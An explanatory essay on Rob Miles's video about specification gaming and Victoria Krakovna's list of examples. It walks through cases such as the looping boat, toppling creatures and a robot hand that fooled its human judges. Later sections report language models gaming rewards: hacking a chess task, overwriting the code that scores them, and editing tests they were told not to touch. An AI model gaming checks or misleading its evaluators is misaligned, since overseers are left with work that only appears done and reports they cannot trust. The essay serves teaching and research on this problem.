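# Rob Miles's "9 Examples of Specification Gaming": the video, its cases and what they show about AI risk

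## The video and the list it draws on

*9 Examples of Specification Gaming* is a 2020 YouTube video by Robert Miles, who explains AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) to general audiences. It runs a little over nine minutes and presents nine cases in which an AI system met its stated objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one, a program playing a boat-racing game circled for points instead of finishing the race. In another, simulated creatures evolved in ways nobody had planned. The cases come from a public list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, started in 2018.

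Miles is a science communicator who focuses on AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). He runs the YouTube channel Rob Miles AI and has helped research groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute explain their work. He also recorded the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, the audio edition of Shah's weekly digest of alignment research. His channel, which requires little or no technical knowledge, follows on from videos he made for Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science. One of Miles's longer series covers *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that lists specification gaming, under the name "reward hacking", as one of five practical problems for the field.

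### What the term covers

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome the designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post on DeepMind's website, uses homework as an example. A teacher rewards correct answers because they usually mean that the student has learned the material. A student who copies a classmate's correct answers gets the same mark without learning anything.

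The mark in that story is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what the teacher cares about. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, traces this observation to Goodhart and Campbell, who made it independently. He divides the remedy into finding metrics closer to the true goal and stopping people from gaming whatever gap remains.

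In AI the proxy is usually a score that a programmer writes down, and most of the cases on Krakovna's list come from two methods that search for high scores by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the actions of a program (the "agent"), and training adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. After enough rounds the agent collects about as much reward as it can find. Nothing in this process measures whether the agent does what the designer actually wanted. In an example on the list from a Twitter user called Custard Smingleigh, a neural network steered a Roomba robot vacuum and was rewarded for speed and penalised whenever the bumper sensors registered a hit. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it has no bumpers on the back.

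An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates with a fitness function, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software this way, once had to fix a sorting routine. The test checked whether the routine's output was in sorted order. GenProg produced a routine that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted.

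The first reader comment under Krakovna's original post, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, an online reference page, objects that words like "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and deliberately violates it. That is a fair objection to the words, since nothing in the Roomba story requires the network to have known what its owner wanted. But the definition still holds, because it refers only to the behaviour, the specification and the designer's intention. A teacher who uses the video would do well to explain this early, because an audience that hears "the AI cheated" will tend to imagine a motive.

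Specification gaming has several other names. The most common is reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend, and many writers treat the two terms as synonyms. Krakovna separates out one kind of case, reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with how the reward is implemented rather than only exploiting how it was defined. In the boat race, the program exploited the definition by maximising a score the designers had chosen badly. In a later review of the list, Krakovna wrote that she knew of no real example of an agent gaining control of the channel that delivers its reward, probably because agents at that time had too few actions available.

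### Krakovna's list

On 2 April 2018, *Specification gaming examples in AI* (Krakovna, 2018) merged several scattered collections of such cases into one spreadsheet and opened a form through which anyone could submit more. The essayist Gwern Branwen kept some cases on a web page, and Stuart Armstrong had a further collection on the forum LessWrong. Alex Irpan had included others in a February 2018 blog post about the difficulties of reinforcement learning, and Joel Lehman and colleagues had gathered anecdotes from researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms.

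She later estimated that she had spent around ten hours in total on the list, including maintenance, and said the hard part had been done by the people who found and summarised the cases. She put the entries into a common format, tidied the summaries, and decided which cases to include.

That last job matters most to anyone who wants to use the list as evidence. The rule in *Specification gaming examples in AI* is that entries should be "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A simulated robot that collects the reward for walking while it slides along the floor would qualify, but one that just walks badly would not. Krakovna also screens out behaviour that is merely surprising. She admits that the category is "somewhat vague", and in the DeepMind post she and her colleagues say they have no objective way to tell unwanted exploits from welcome inventions, which they place at opposite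 ends of a spectrum of unexpected solutions. Their example of a welcome invention is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its match against Lee Sedol and which astonished human experts.

Some entries don't clearly fit the rule. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet that dates from April 2024 or earlier, includes a simulated body that was supposed to learn to run but took up hopping, diving and "pigeon jumps" to raise its reward. That looks at least as much like an odd solution as a hack. Another entry describes an agent that makes a key reappear in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, with a note that this may be an intentional feature of the game rather than a bug. A third describes a robot arm with a deliberately disabled gripper, which learned to hit a box so that the gripper opened. Whether that is a loophole or resourcefulness depends on what the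 researchers hoped to see. Most entries are unambiguous, but the total shouldn't be read as a count of equally clear failures.

The list has grown unevenly. It had 30 entries in April 2018. Krakovna's later review mentions 20 additions through the form, which makes about 50, and the DeepMind post of 21 April 2020 gives the figure as around 60. The saved copy has 62, the most recent from a 2021 paper. So the list roughly doubled in its first two years and then barely grew for some time. A newer version includes language models, among them Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and breaks each description into parts. For an evolved program that was meant to land an aircraft, for example, the intended goal is a safe landing, the misspecified goal is a landing with the smallest *measured* force on the aircraft, and the behaviour was to create forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and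 recorded them as zero.

Twelve of the 62 entries in the copy are credited to Lehman and colleagues and ten to Branwen, so those two collections account for about a third of the list. Four entries were submitted anonymously. The oldest sources are articles from 1983 and 1984 about Eurisko, a program that won a fleet-building game tournament two years running by exploiting gaps in the rules. One of its fleets consisted largely of an enormous number of stationary, defenceless ships. Most entries cite a research paper, but the source for the Roomba case is a tweet. The source for another case, an image classifier that supposedly worked out its answers from where files were stored on the hard drive, is a comment on the website Hacker News. The spreadsheet has a column for each case's original source, which makes the weaker sources easy to spot.

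Krakovna expected less interest than she got. In November 2018, *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System*, an article on the electronics hobbyist website Hackaday, introduced the list to its readers with the comparison of a child who agrees to go to bed and then doesn't sleep. One of its examples was a classifier that judged skin lesions more likely to be cancerous if the photograph had a ruler in it. That case is missing from the later copy of the list, which is consistent with Krakovna's description of herself as a curator, though she may have dropped it for other reasons. A comment under the version of *Specification gaming examples in AI* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, reports that a burst of attention had brought in new submissions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a later brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains specification gaming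 to policymakers. A University of Illinois lecture on reinforcement learning from spring 2026 still points students to the list, calling it "an entertaining list".

### The video's reception and its follow-up

Miles's video was circulating by 7 May 2020, sixteen days after the DeepMind post. That morning Bennett (2020), in *AI Gone wrong*, recommended it to a mailing list for system safety engineers hosted at Bielefeld University in Germany. Bennett described it as a humorous treatment of "specification errors for AI", light-hearted for trying times but with a serious message. Just over an hour later Ladkin (2020), in *AI Gone wrong*, seconded the recommendation. Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, wrote that he normally has no patience for videos of nine minutes or more, "but this one was so on point".

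Two messages are a small sample, and both came from people already disposed to care about bad specifications. They are worth reporting because engineers who work on the safety of conventional systems, with no evident stake in arguments about advanced AI, saw their own subject in the video. Bennett even described it in his profession's vocabulary. The exchange doesn't show how many people the video persuaded, or of what.

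Three years later, Miles narrated Rational Animations' *Specification gaming* (1 December 2023), an animated video that refers viewers to the earlier one for more cases. He says in it that he "just picked nine particularly interesting examples" and that the effect "happens all the time". Nine cases chosen for their interest can show that specification gaming occurs and how varied it is, but they can't show how often it occurs, so they don't support his claim about frequency. The full list can't show this either, because it includes only cases where specification gaming was found and doesn't count the systems that behaved as intended.

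The 2023 video opens with a thought experiment rather than a list. The thought experiment comes from an earlier Rational Animations film, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, and involves an imaginary device that grants wishes by changing the probability of events. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be as far from it as possible. The building explodes and flings her body clear. Miles then calls the goals that people give to machines "leaky" in the same way and gives everyday examples of the problem. Students can cram for an exam without understanding the subject, and a channel that paid a bot farm for views would raise its view count without teaching anyone anything.

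Miles describes only two machine cases in full. In one, a robot arm had to stack one Lego block on another and flipped a block over instead. In the other, a simulated hand hovered between a ball and the camera, so that the people judging it thought it had grasped the ball. He uses the second case to answer the obvious suggestion that humans should simply give the reward themselves, since human approval is also an imperfect proxy for the intended goal.

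Miles says that a flipped block in a simulation hurts nobody, but the same kind of error could matter in medicine, recommender systems or the stock market. He quickly moves on to systems that are at least as capable as humans and free to act in the world. If the core objective of such a system is even slightly wrong, he says, the error might be deadly for individuals or for civilisation. He gives no example for this last step and leaves the scenarios behind it to later videos in the series.

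## How the boat race, the evolved creatures and the other cases work

The boat race and the evolved creatures come from the 2020 video, and the Lego block and the robot hand come from the 2023 one. The other cases below come from Krakovna's list, and a teacher should credit them to it. The name "evolved creatures" is ambiguous because seven entries on the list have that heading, including three from the researcher Karl Sims.

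These cases have different causes. A designer can measure the wrong thing, add intermediate rewards worth more than completing the task, train in a simulator with a bug, or rely on a judge that can't see what happened.

### The boat race

OpenAI first described the boat race in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It had just started running experiments in Universe, its software for training and measuring AI agents on games, and had included a boat-racing game called CoastRunners in an internal benchmark. Players of CoastRunners score points by hitting targets laid out along the route, not by progressing around the course. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well.

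The trained boat found an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Its score was also higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally. This second comparison is more informative, because a very good racer might also beat the average human.

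Accounts differ on what the reward was. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent got "a shaping reward" for hitting green blocks, which sounds as if the researchers had added points to help it learn. OpenAI describes no such addition. The reward was the game's own score, and Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), from a textbook on value alignment, agrees, though the textbook wrongly calls CoastRunners an Atari game. CSET describes the boat as "repeatedly setting itself on fire", which makes the fire sound like part of the method, but OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that burning earned points.

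An invented example shows how looping can outscore racing. Suppose the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each. A boat that races properly hits each target once and finishes in 100 seconds with 400 points. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every 5 seconds, so it scores 600 points in the same time. Racing would score higher only if the bonus for finishing exceeded 200 points. If the episode (one run of the game) lasts 200 seconds, the circling boat scores 1,200 points and the bonus would have to exceed 800.

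In the longer episode, the boat could loop for 100 seconds and then race, which would score 600 points more than racing straight away, however large the bonus. To make the boat finish promptly, the designer would have to deduct more than 6 points for every second it takes, or stop awarding points for the same target twice.

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* describes following the racetrack as a local maximum of the boat's score, meaning that small departures from it lose points. Circling is the global maximum, in a region where a higher score no longer means better racing. A weaker learning algorithm might never have moved from following the track to circling. Krakovna and colleagues write that, in specification gaming generally, a slight error in the objective may do no harm until the algorithm is good enough to find it.

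OpenAI proposed several remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race, or people could rate its runs as it trained. It could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. OpenAI warned that this kind of inference could go wrong. An agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

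### Shaping rewards and the loop that earns nothing

Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. An agent that gets a reward only at the finish line may never reach it by chance, and so have nothing to learn from. But the agent may learn to collect the intermediate rewards even when doing so doesn't help it complete the task.

*Specification Gaming Examples* has two old cases of this. In 1998 Randlov and Alstrom trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for staying upright and getting closer but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in a stable loop. The loop must have approached the goal and then receded, because a circle centred on the goal, as the entry's "around the goal" might suggest, would never bring the bicycle closer. If the distance varied between 60 and 100 metres (invented figures again)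 and each metre gained earned 1 point, every lap would earn 40 points. The other case, sourced to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, is a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball. It learned to go to the ball and vibrate against it, touching it as fast as possible.

That same paper, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, contains the standard cure, potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, that gives every state of the world a single number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

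F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. With γ = 1 the extra reward is simply the change in potential. An agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A collects

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so they cancel. If Φ is 100 at A, 110 at B and 120 at C, the agent gains 10 going from A to B, gains another 10 going from B to C, and loses 20 returning to A. The same happens on a closed loop of any length.

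When γ is below 1, the discounted total of the extra rewards after n steps is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. If Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as n grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't change, so the extra rewards don't alter which strategy is best. In an episode that ends, the designer also has to give every possible final state the same potential, or the agent can gain extra reward by choosing where to stop.

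For the bicycle, a potential that rises as the rider nears the goal would subtract as much reward on the outward half of the loop as it added on the inward half. The boat is a harder case because potential-based shaping preserves the best strategy for the underlying reward. In CoastRunners, the target points were the whole reward, not shaping added to a reward for finishing, so somebody would still have had to write a reward for finishing.

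### Creatures that scored by falling over

Sims's creatures had bodies made of connected blocks and a small neural network that drove the joints. Body and network evolved together, so evolution could change a creature's shape as well as its movements. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) shows successful ones swimming, walking, jumping, following and competing for a green cube, and points to a separate reel of "bloopers".

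*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Sims co-authored, describes his attempt to evolve creatures that could travel on land. He scored each one on its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds, hoping for clever limbs or snake-like motion. The creatures instead evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to get further.

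Sims ignored vertical speed, so a falling creature scored only for its sideways travel. If a rigid tower 20 metres tall topples while its foot stays in place, its centre of mass ends up 10 metres to one side. Over ten seconds, that averages 1 metre per second without any joint moving. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much if it lands in time, so selection keeps favouring height. Walking requires several parts to move in coordination, which random variation is much less likely to produce.

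Sims's published fix was to let each body settle under gravity before scoring began, which used up the energy stored in its height. Some retellings wrongly say he simply capped the height.

Peter Krcah had similar trouble in 2008 when he bred creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but it occasionally produced a motionless tower. So he switched to scoring the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better. Each had a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, and it kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new measure failed because it tracked a block chosen in advance. If Krcah had measured whichever block was lowest at each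 moment, the fall would have scored almost nothing, since the head is near the ground when the foot is up.

### The Lego block and the mushrooms

Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm wasn't touching the block. Turning the red block upside down on the table raises its bottom face to the same height as stacking it does. The arm flipped the block, which is easier than lifting it and placing it on the blue one.

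A reader of the LessWrong copy of the post by Krakovna and colleagues asked why the arm didn't put the red block upside down *on* the blue one, which would have raised its bottom face even higher. According to the entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the reward was for getting the face above a threshold, in which case extra height was worth nothing. If the reward did keep rising with height, the reader may be right that the flip was a local maximum and going further took too much effort. Krakovna and colleagues note that a better specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom one and the red block's bottom to line up with the blue block's top, both of which are obvious conditions once someone has seen the flip.

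Retellings have distorted the mushroom case more than any other on the list. Hackaday describes an AI trained to tell toxic mushrooms from edible ones that proved unreliable in the real world. *Specification Gaming Examples* refers to "input images". Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) were studying how neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones, and their experiment didn't involve identifying real fungi. They evolved simulated agents that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They reshuffled which objects were edible in every generation so that agents couldn't inherit the answers.

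Some of the best networks had almost no connections and used little of their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so an agent could score perfectly by reversing whatever had happened last time. Randomising the order solved the problem. The fault was in the test rather than the score, which measured the skill fairly. Krakovna and colleagues can still count this as a bad specification, because their definition of the term includes the training environment.

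### Bugs in the simulator

The tall creatures obeyed the laws of physics, but some of Sims's other creatures broke them by exploiting errors in the simulation. He scored swimmers on speed, and his first simulator calculated motion by a simple method that became inaccurate when parts moved fast. Creatures that twitched small body parts built up these errors, which added energy from no physical source and drove them quickly through the water. Some jumpers triggered a fault in the collision code by knocking the corners of two body parts together, and the fault threw them into the air.

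A soft-bodied robot evolved by Cheney and colleagues (2013) exploited a time-saving rule in its simulator, which took smaller time steps for bodies with more cells because it treated them as less stable. Evolution reduced the bodies to a few cells, which made the steps large. The lowest cells could then sink into the floor between steps, and the simulator pushed them back out with a force that made the creature vibrate across the ground. In a 2019 entry by the YouTuber Code Bullet, a simulated walker hooked its legs together and slid. The aircraft-landing program, which relied on overflowing forces, is a similar case. In all three, the designers had chosen a sensible enough score, but the simulator rewarded behavior that would not have earned that score in the real world.

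### Judges that the behaviour fools

The robot hand comes from work by Christiano and colleagues (2017), who did not write the reward themselves. People judged the agent's behaviour, a second program called a reward model learned to predict their judgements, and the agent trained to score well with the reward model. According to CSET, the method taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from a few hundred comparisons between pairs of videos.

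In the grasping task, however, the human evaluators saw the hand only through a camera, so they approved when it hovered where it appeared to be grasping the object. Hovering was also easier than grasping. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes this with "pretend", another word that implies a motive the training doesn't require.

Classifiers used to judge success fail in a similar way. Singh (2019) trained a classifier on images of a finished task, in which a robot had to push an object onto a marker, and used the classifier's confidence as the robot's reward. The robot moved its arm in a peculiar way that was not among the labelled failures in the training data, and the classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 even though the object was not on the marker.

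### Gaming the design and tampering with the implementation

A team at the University of Freiburg used an evolutionary algorithm to maximise the score in the Atari game Qbert. One program completed the first level in a particular sequence, after which the game failed to move on to the next. The platforms blinked and the program kept gaining points, reaching nearly a million. The previous record was around 24,000. Krakovna has elsewhere put the program's score at "millions", which is too high. Lehman and colleagues add that even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, hadn't known about the bug.

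Krakovna distinguishes this case from the boat race, where the boat exploited the *design* of a score that worked as its makers intended. The Qbert program broke the game's own rules, so she counted its exploit as tampering with the *implementation*. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* makes the same distinction, defining the design specification as the stated objective and the implementation specification as the code that runs. If the code had no bugs, the boat could still score points by looping, but the Qbert program could not score them from the blinking platforms.

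Sources differ on whether another Qbert exploit relied on a bug. The program lured an enemy into following it off the edge, died, collected points for the kill and did it again. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, the points were enough to earn an extra life, so the program would have been playing within the rules. Lehman and colleagues, who include Patryk Chrabaszcz of the Freiburg team, write that the game failed to count the death, which makes it a bug.

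The label "tampering" doesn't fit Qbert's blinking platforms well. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* illustrates tampering with an agent that should deliver diamonds but alters its reward function so that rocks count too. The Qbert program did not alter its scoring rule. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues were treating simulator bugs as a separate class and keeping "reward tampering" for agents that manipulate the objective itself, for instance by hijacking the computer that stores it. This narrower usage is easier to apply, and under it the Qbert case is a bug exploit.

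GenProg, the program-repair system, came closer to tampering. In one experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which every candidate received perfect marks. *Specification Gaming Examples* uses the word "learn" for this, which is too strong, because the deletion helped every candidate equally and so gave the one responsible no selective advantage.

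In 2019, Krakovna said she knew of no agent that had taken control of its reward channel, but language models have since made that remark out of date. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* presents a training method that keeps models from learning to overwrite the function that evaluates their code. This problem can arise only because these models, unlike the boat, can edit the function that scores them. The objective also doesn't have to be a numerical reward. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, researchers instructed models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often hacked the task without being prompted to, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

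## What the examples are meant to prove, and how to teach from them

In his 2023 narration, Miles gets from a flipped Lego block to a threat to civilisation in a few sentences. The argument behind that move has five steps:

1. The objectives people give to AI systems are proxies for what they want.
2. A system that searches hard for a high score tends to find the places where the proxy and the goal come apart.
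3. Designers don't foresee all of those places.
4. Stronger optimisers (systems better at finding high scores) find more of them.
5. More capable systems will act in settings where each error costs more.

The cases directly support the claims that objectives can be proxies and that optimisers can find the gaps between a proxy and the intended goal. CoastRunners alone shows that both can happen. The old cases offer, at best, testimony about how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues judge that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is "likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners". That judgement compares types of surprise and doesn't estimate what share of experiments went wrong.

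The claim about foresight is hard to establish from these cases. Nearly every one surprised somebody, but when a designer spots a gap in advance and closes it, nobody writes an anecdote. The cases therefore prove that competent people miss gaps, but not how many they catch. Krakovna and colleagues expect misses because the wrong assumptions are mostly about details that never occurred to the designer, and complex tasks have more details. Their example is an imaginary traffic system whose designers take for granted that the routing infrastructure has no security holes.

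A list of one-off cases can't show that stronger optimisers find more gaps, because the task and the algorithm change from case to case. To test that, researchers would have to hold the objective fixed and vary the optimiser. The claim about more harmful errors depends on where people deploy AI and whether gaming carries over to those settings, and the example of a simulated boat isn't evidence about either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates two studies of reward hacking in language models as a consistent but weak positive signal. In one of them, models trained on increasingly gameable tasks later rewrote their own reward function. They did so less than 1 percent of the time, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate it.

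### Closing loopholes one at a time

Krakovna says she likes to show many cases because people who see just one tend to reply that the designer can close that loophole. She writes that seeing 50 makes it easier to recognize that this approach doesn't scale, since 50 loopholes are much less obvious in hindsight than any single one.

This is a plausible account of how audiences react, but it is incomplete as an argument. The 50 cases come from dozens of different tasks, usually with one loophole each, and in several of them a single change was enough. Sims let his creatures settle before scoring them, and the mushroom researchers shuffled the food. Fixing fifty such tasks would be tedious but possible. Some remedies also cover a whole class of exploits, as potential-based shaping does for loops. To show that patching doesn't scale, you need a task that keeps producing new loopholes after each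 patch. Krcah's jumping creatures come closest among the old cases, but they stop at two rounds.

Researchers have since run the missing test. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a repeated cycle where a "hacker" looks for dishonest ways to pass a coding test and a "fixer" blocks them. On KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics chips, the success rate of publicly reported exploits fell from 62 percent to zero, and honest solutions still passed. On Terminal Bench, a more varied set of command-line tasks, it fell only from 50 to 39 percent. Letting the hacker read the checking code helped, and defences built that way cut the exploit success rate of one strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39 to 17 percent on Terminal Bench.

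Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, kept patching for much longer. They trained a language model to score well under simulated regulations, such as airline ticket rules and drug patent law. After each round, the simulation added a written patch to the rules for every successful exploit, and any strategy that violated a patch scored nothing. In the five environments that ran for 100 rounds, most of the best scores came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Many patches banned a scheme's wording but not its mechanism, so the model continued the same scheme in more compliant language.

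This is the best support for Krakovna's claim, but language models wrote the patches, and a human regulator might have written better ones. Many of the later loopholes also scored poorly, which suggests that the patches did make exploits less rewarding. On this evidence, closing loopholes one by one works for narrow tasks but isn't enough for broad ones.

Developers do it anyway, on a large scale. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during one training run. Some closed leaks, such as feedback that revealed the names of hidden tests, while others repaired broken tasks. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes patching until a dedicated "hack agent" could find no successful exploit in any environment. That is a sensible place to stop, but it only rules out exploits that agent could find.

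### Stronger optimisers

Krakovna and colleagues concluded in 2020, without measurements, that correct specification could matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm can find exploits that a poorer one misses. Researchers' skill at specification therefore has to improve too. They also pointed out, again without measurements, that somebody who only develops algorithms should welcome gaming, since it means the algorithm is good at finding high scores.

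In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) built four simulated environments with deliberately flawed rewards and compared the flawed (proxy) reward with the true one. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the neural network, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some settings, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

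One environment was a highway with a merging ramp, where the agent controlled a few of the cars. The true goal was short commutes, and the proxy was average speed. A large enough network learned to hold its car still on the ramp so that traffic on the highway never had to slow down. To use invented numbers, if ten cars merge and all drive at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If one blocks the ramp and the other nine drive at 30, the average rises to 27, even though the people on the ramp never finish their commute. Small networks didn't learn to do this, so a designer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

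Later work makes it necessary to separate two meanings of "stronger". One is more optimisation by the same system, for which there is good evidence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) trained language models against a learned reward model, while a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result: the gold reward first rises with the square root of K, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and then declines. Early on, quadrupling K doubles the gain. Past the peak, further optimisation lowers the gold reward while the learned reward model's score still looks fine.

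The other meaning is a more capable system, and the results on this conflict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of size). Both peaked at almost the same K and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. According to a footnote, this contradicts other internal findings.

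Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got both answers in one study. They trained story-writing models of four sizes, with another language model as the judge. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest writer's story quality peaked near step 130 and then declined. The next largest peaked near step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. When the judge answered directly, larger writers wrote better stories. The two judges were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause, and a third model, not human readers, made the final measurement of quality.

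Tests of coding agents don't settle the question either. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that more capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant trend over time. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better agents did on visible tests than on hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never zero. However, the gap also includes the effect of unintentional bugs, which weaker models presumably write more often.

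The trend could go either way because a more capable system can find more exploits but can also do more tasks properly, and then it has less to gain from a shortcut. The claim that stronger optimisers can find gaps that weaker ones miss is well supported, but a teacher should avoid concluding from it that stronger systems will game their objectives more often, which is not well supported.

### The cases in courses

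MIT's *Week 2*, a reading list on outer alignment (giving an AI system the right objective), starts with the 2020 DeepMind post. It then lists OpenAI's work on training language models to follow instructions, a study in which such models learned to mislead the people rating them, and one on models that deceive users under pressure. The DeepMind post pairs well with the study of misled raters because those raters are in the same position as the people who thought the simulated hand had grasped the ball, so students can see for themselves that both cases involve the same mechanism.

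BlueDot Impact's *Resources*, from an online course in AI safety, also opens with toy cases. It then introduces instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would adopt similar means, such as acquiring power. The course calls this idea a "bridge" between today's narrow examples and large-scale disempowerment by AI. Presenting it as a separate step is honest, because a learner can accept everything about the Lego block example and still reject the link to disempowerment.

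Hasegawa-Johnson's Illinois lecture, *Reward Hacking*, starts with AlphaGo to show that trial and error can discover strategies the system's teachers didn't know. It then turns to failures, including a pinball program that nudged the table forever so that the ball kept crossing one scoring switch. This order is worth copying. The lecture is less careful later, when a slide headed "Can an AI kill?" mentions a man whose chatbot encouraged him to kill the Queen. Nothing on the slide involves a system exploiting a score, so students could come away thinking that every harm from AI is specification gaming.

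### An exercise

Because loopholes look obvious afterwards, learners should commit to a prediction before they see the result. The Lego case works well for this.

The teacher can describe the task, putting a red block on top of a blue one, and ask everyone to write a scoring rule using only things a simulator can measure, such as positions, contacts and time. Learners then swap rules and write down the laziest behaviour that would earn full marks. Next, the teacher shows them the rule from the 2017 experiment, collects their predictions, and plays the clip of the arm flipping the block. A real brick helps show which face is the "bottom". One reader of the LessWrong copy of the post by Krakovna and colleagues at first took the word to mean whichever face was lowest, when it meant the hollow underside.

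Then the class patches the rule. Somebody will probably propose that the red block must be upright and lined up with the top of the blue one. The teacher can ask what could still go wrong. If the arm gets the reward the instant those conditions hold, it could toss the red block so that it passes through the right position on its way down. If the block has to stay there for five seconds, a leaning pile that collapses in the sixth would still earn the reward. For each patch, the teacher can ask whether it bans the behaviour the class has just seen or removes the reason for it. In the boat race, fencing off the lagoon would ban the behaviour, while rewarding each target only once would remove the reason for it.

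The teacher can count how many people predicted the flip. If most did, that is some evidence against the claim that designers don't foresee the gaps, and the teacher should admit it. However, people in a lesson about loopholes look harder for them than an engineer who wants a robot to work. The teacher can also include a task where the system did exactly what its designers wanted. Otherwise the class learns to expect failure every time, and the cases don't justify that expectation.

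### Common misreadings

Learners often say that the boat cheated on purpose. The example of the toppling creatures corrects this most quickly, because nobody thinks a rigid tower intends to cheat. Language models need more careful explanation, because they can read what the user asked for. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models wrote an explicit rationale in 72 percent of their exploits, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving.

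The boat had only a score and no instruction to finish the race, so others are wrong to say that it broke its instructions. Some models that Zhong and colleagues tested did disobey, because they edited the tests after the researchers had told them not to.

After nine cases in a row, people also start to call every surprising solution gaming, but whether it is depends on whether the intended outcome happened. The standard example of a surprising solution that isn't gaming is AlphaGo's Move 37, from its second game against Lee Sedol. The move helped AlphaGo win, which was both its objective and what its makers wanted.

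Move 167 of the same game, which Hasegawa-Johnson uses, is a better discussion question. Most observers thought it was a mistake, but later analysis suggested that it made a narrow win much more likely. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. If its makers had wanted it to win by large margins, the same move would have been specification gaming.

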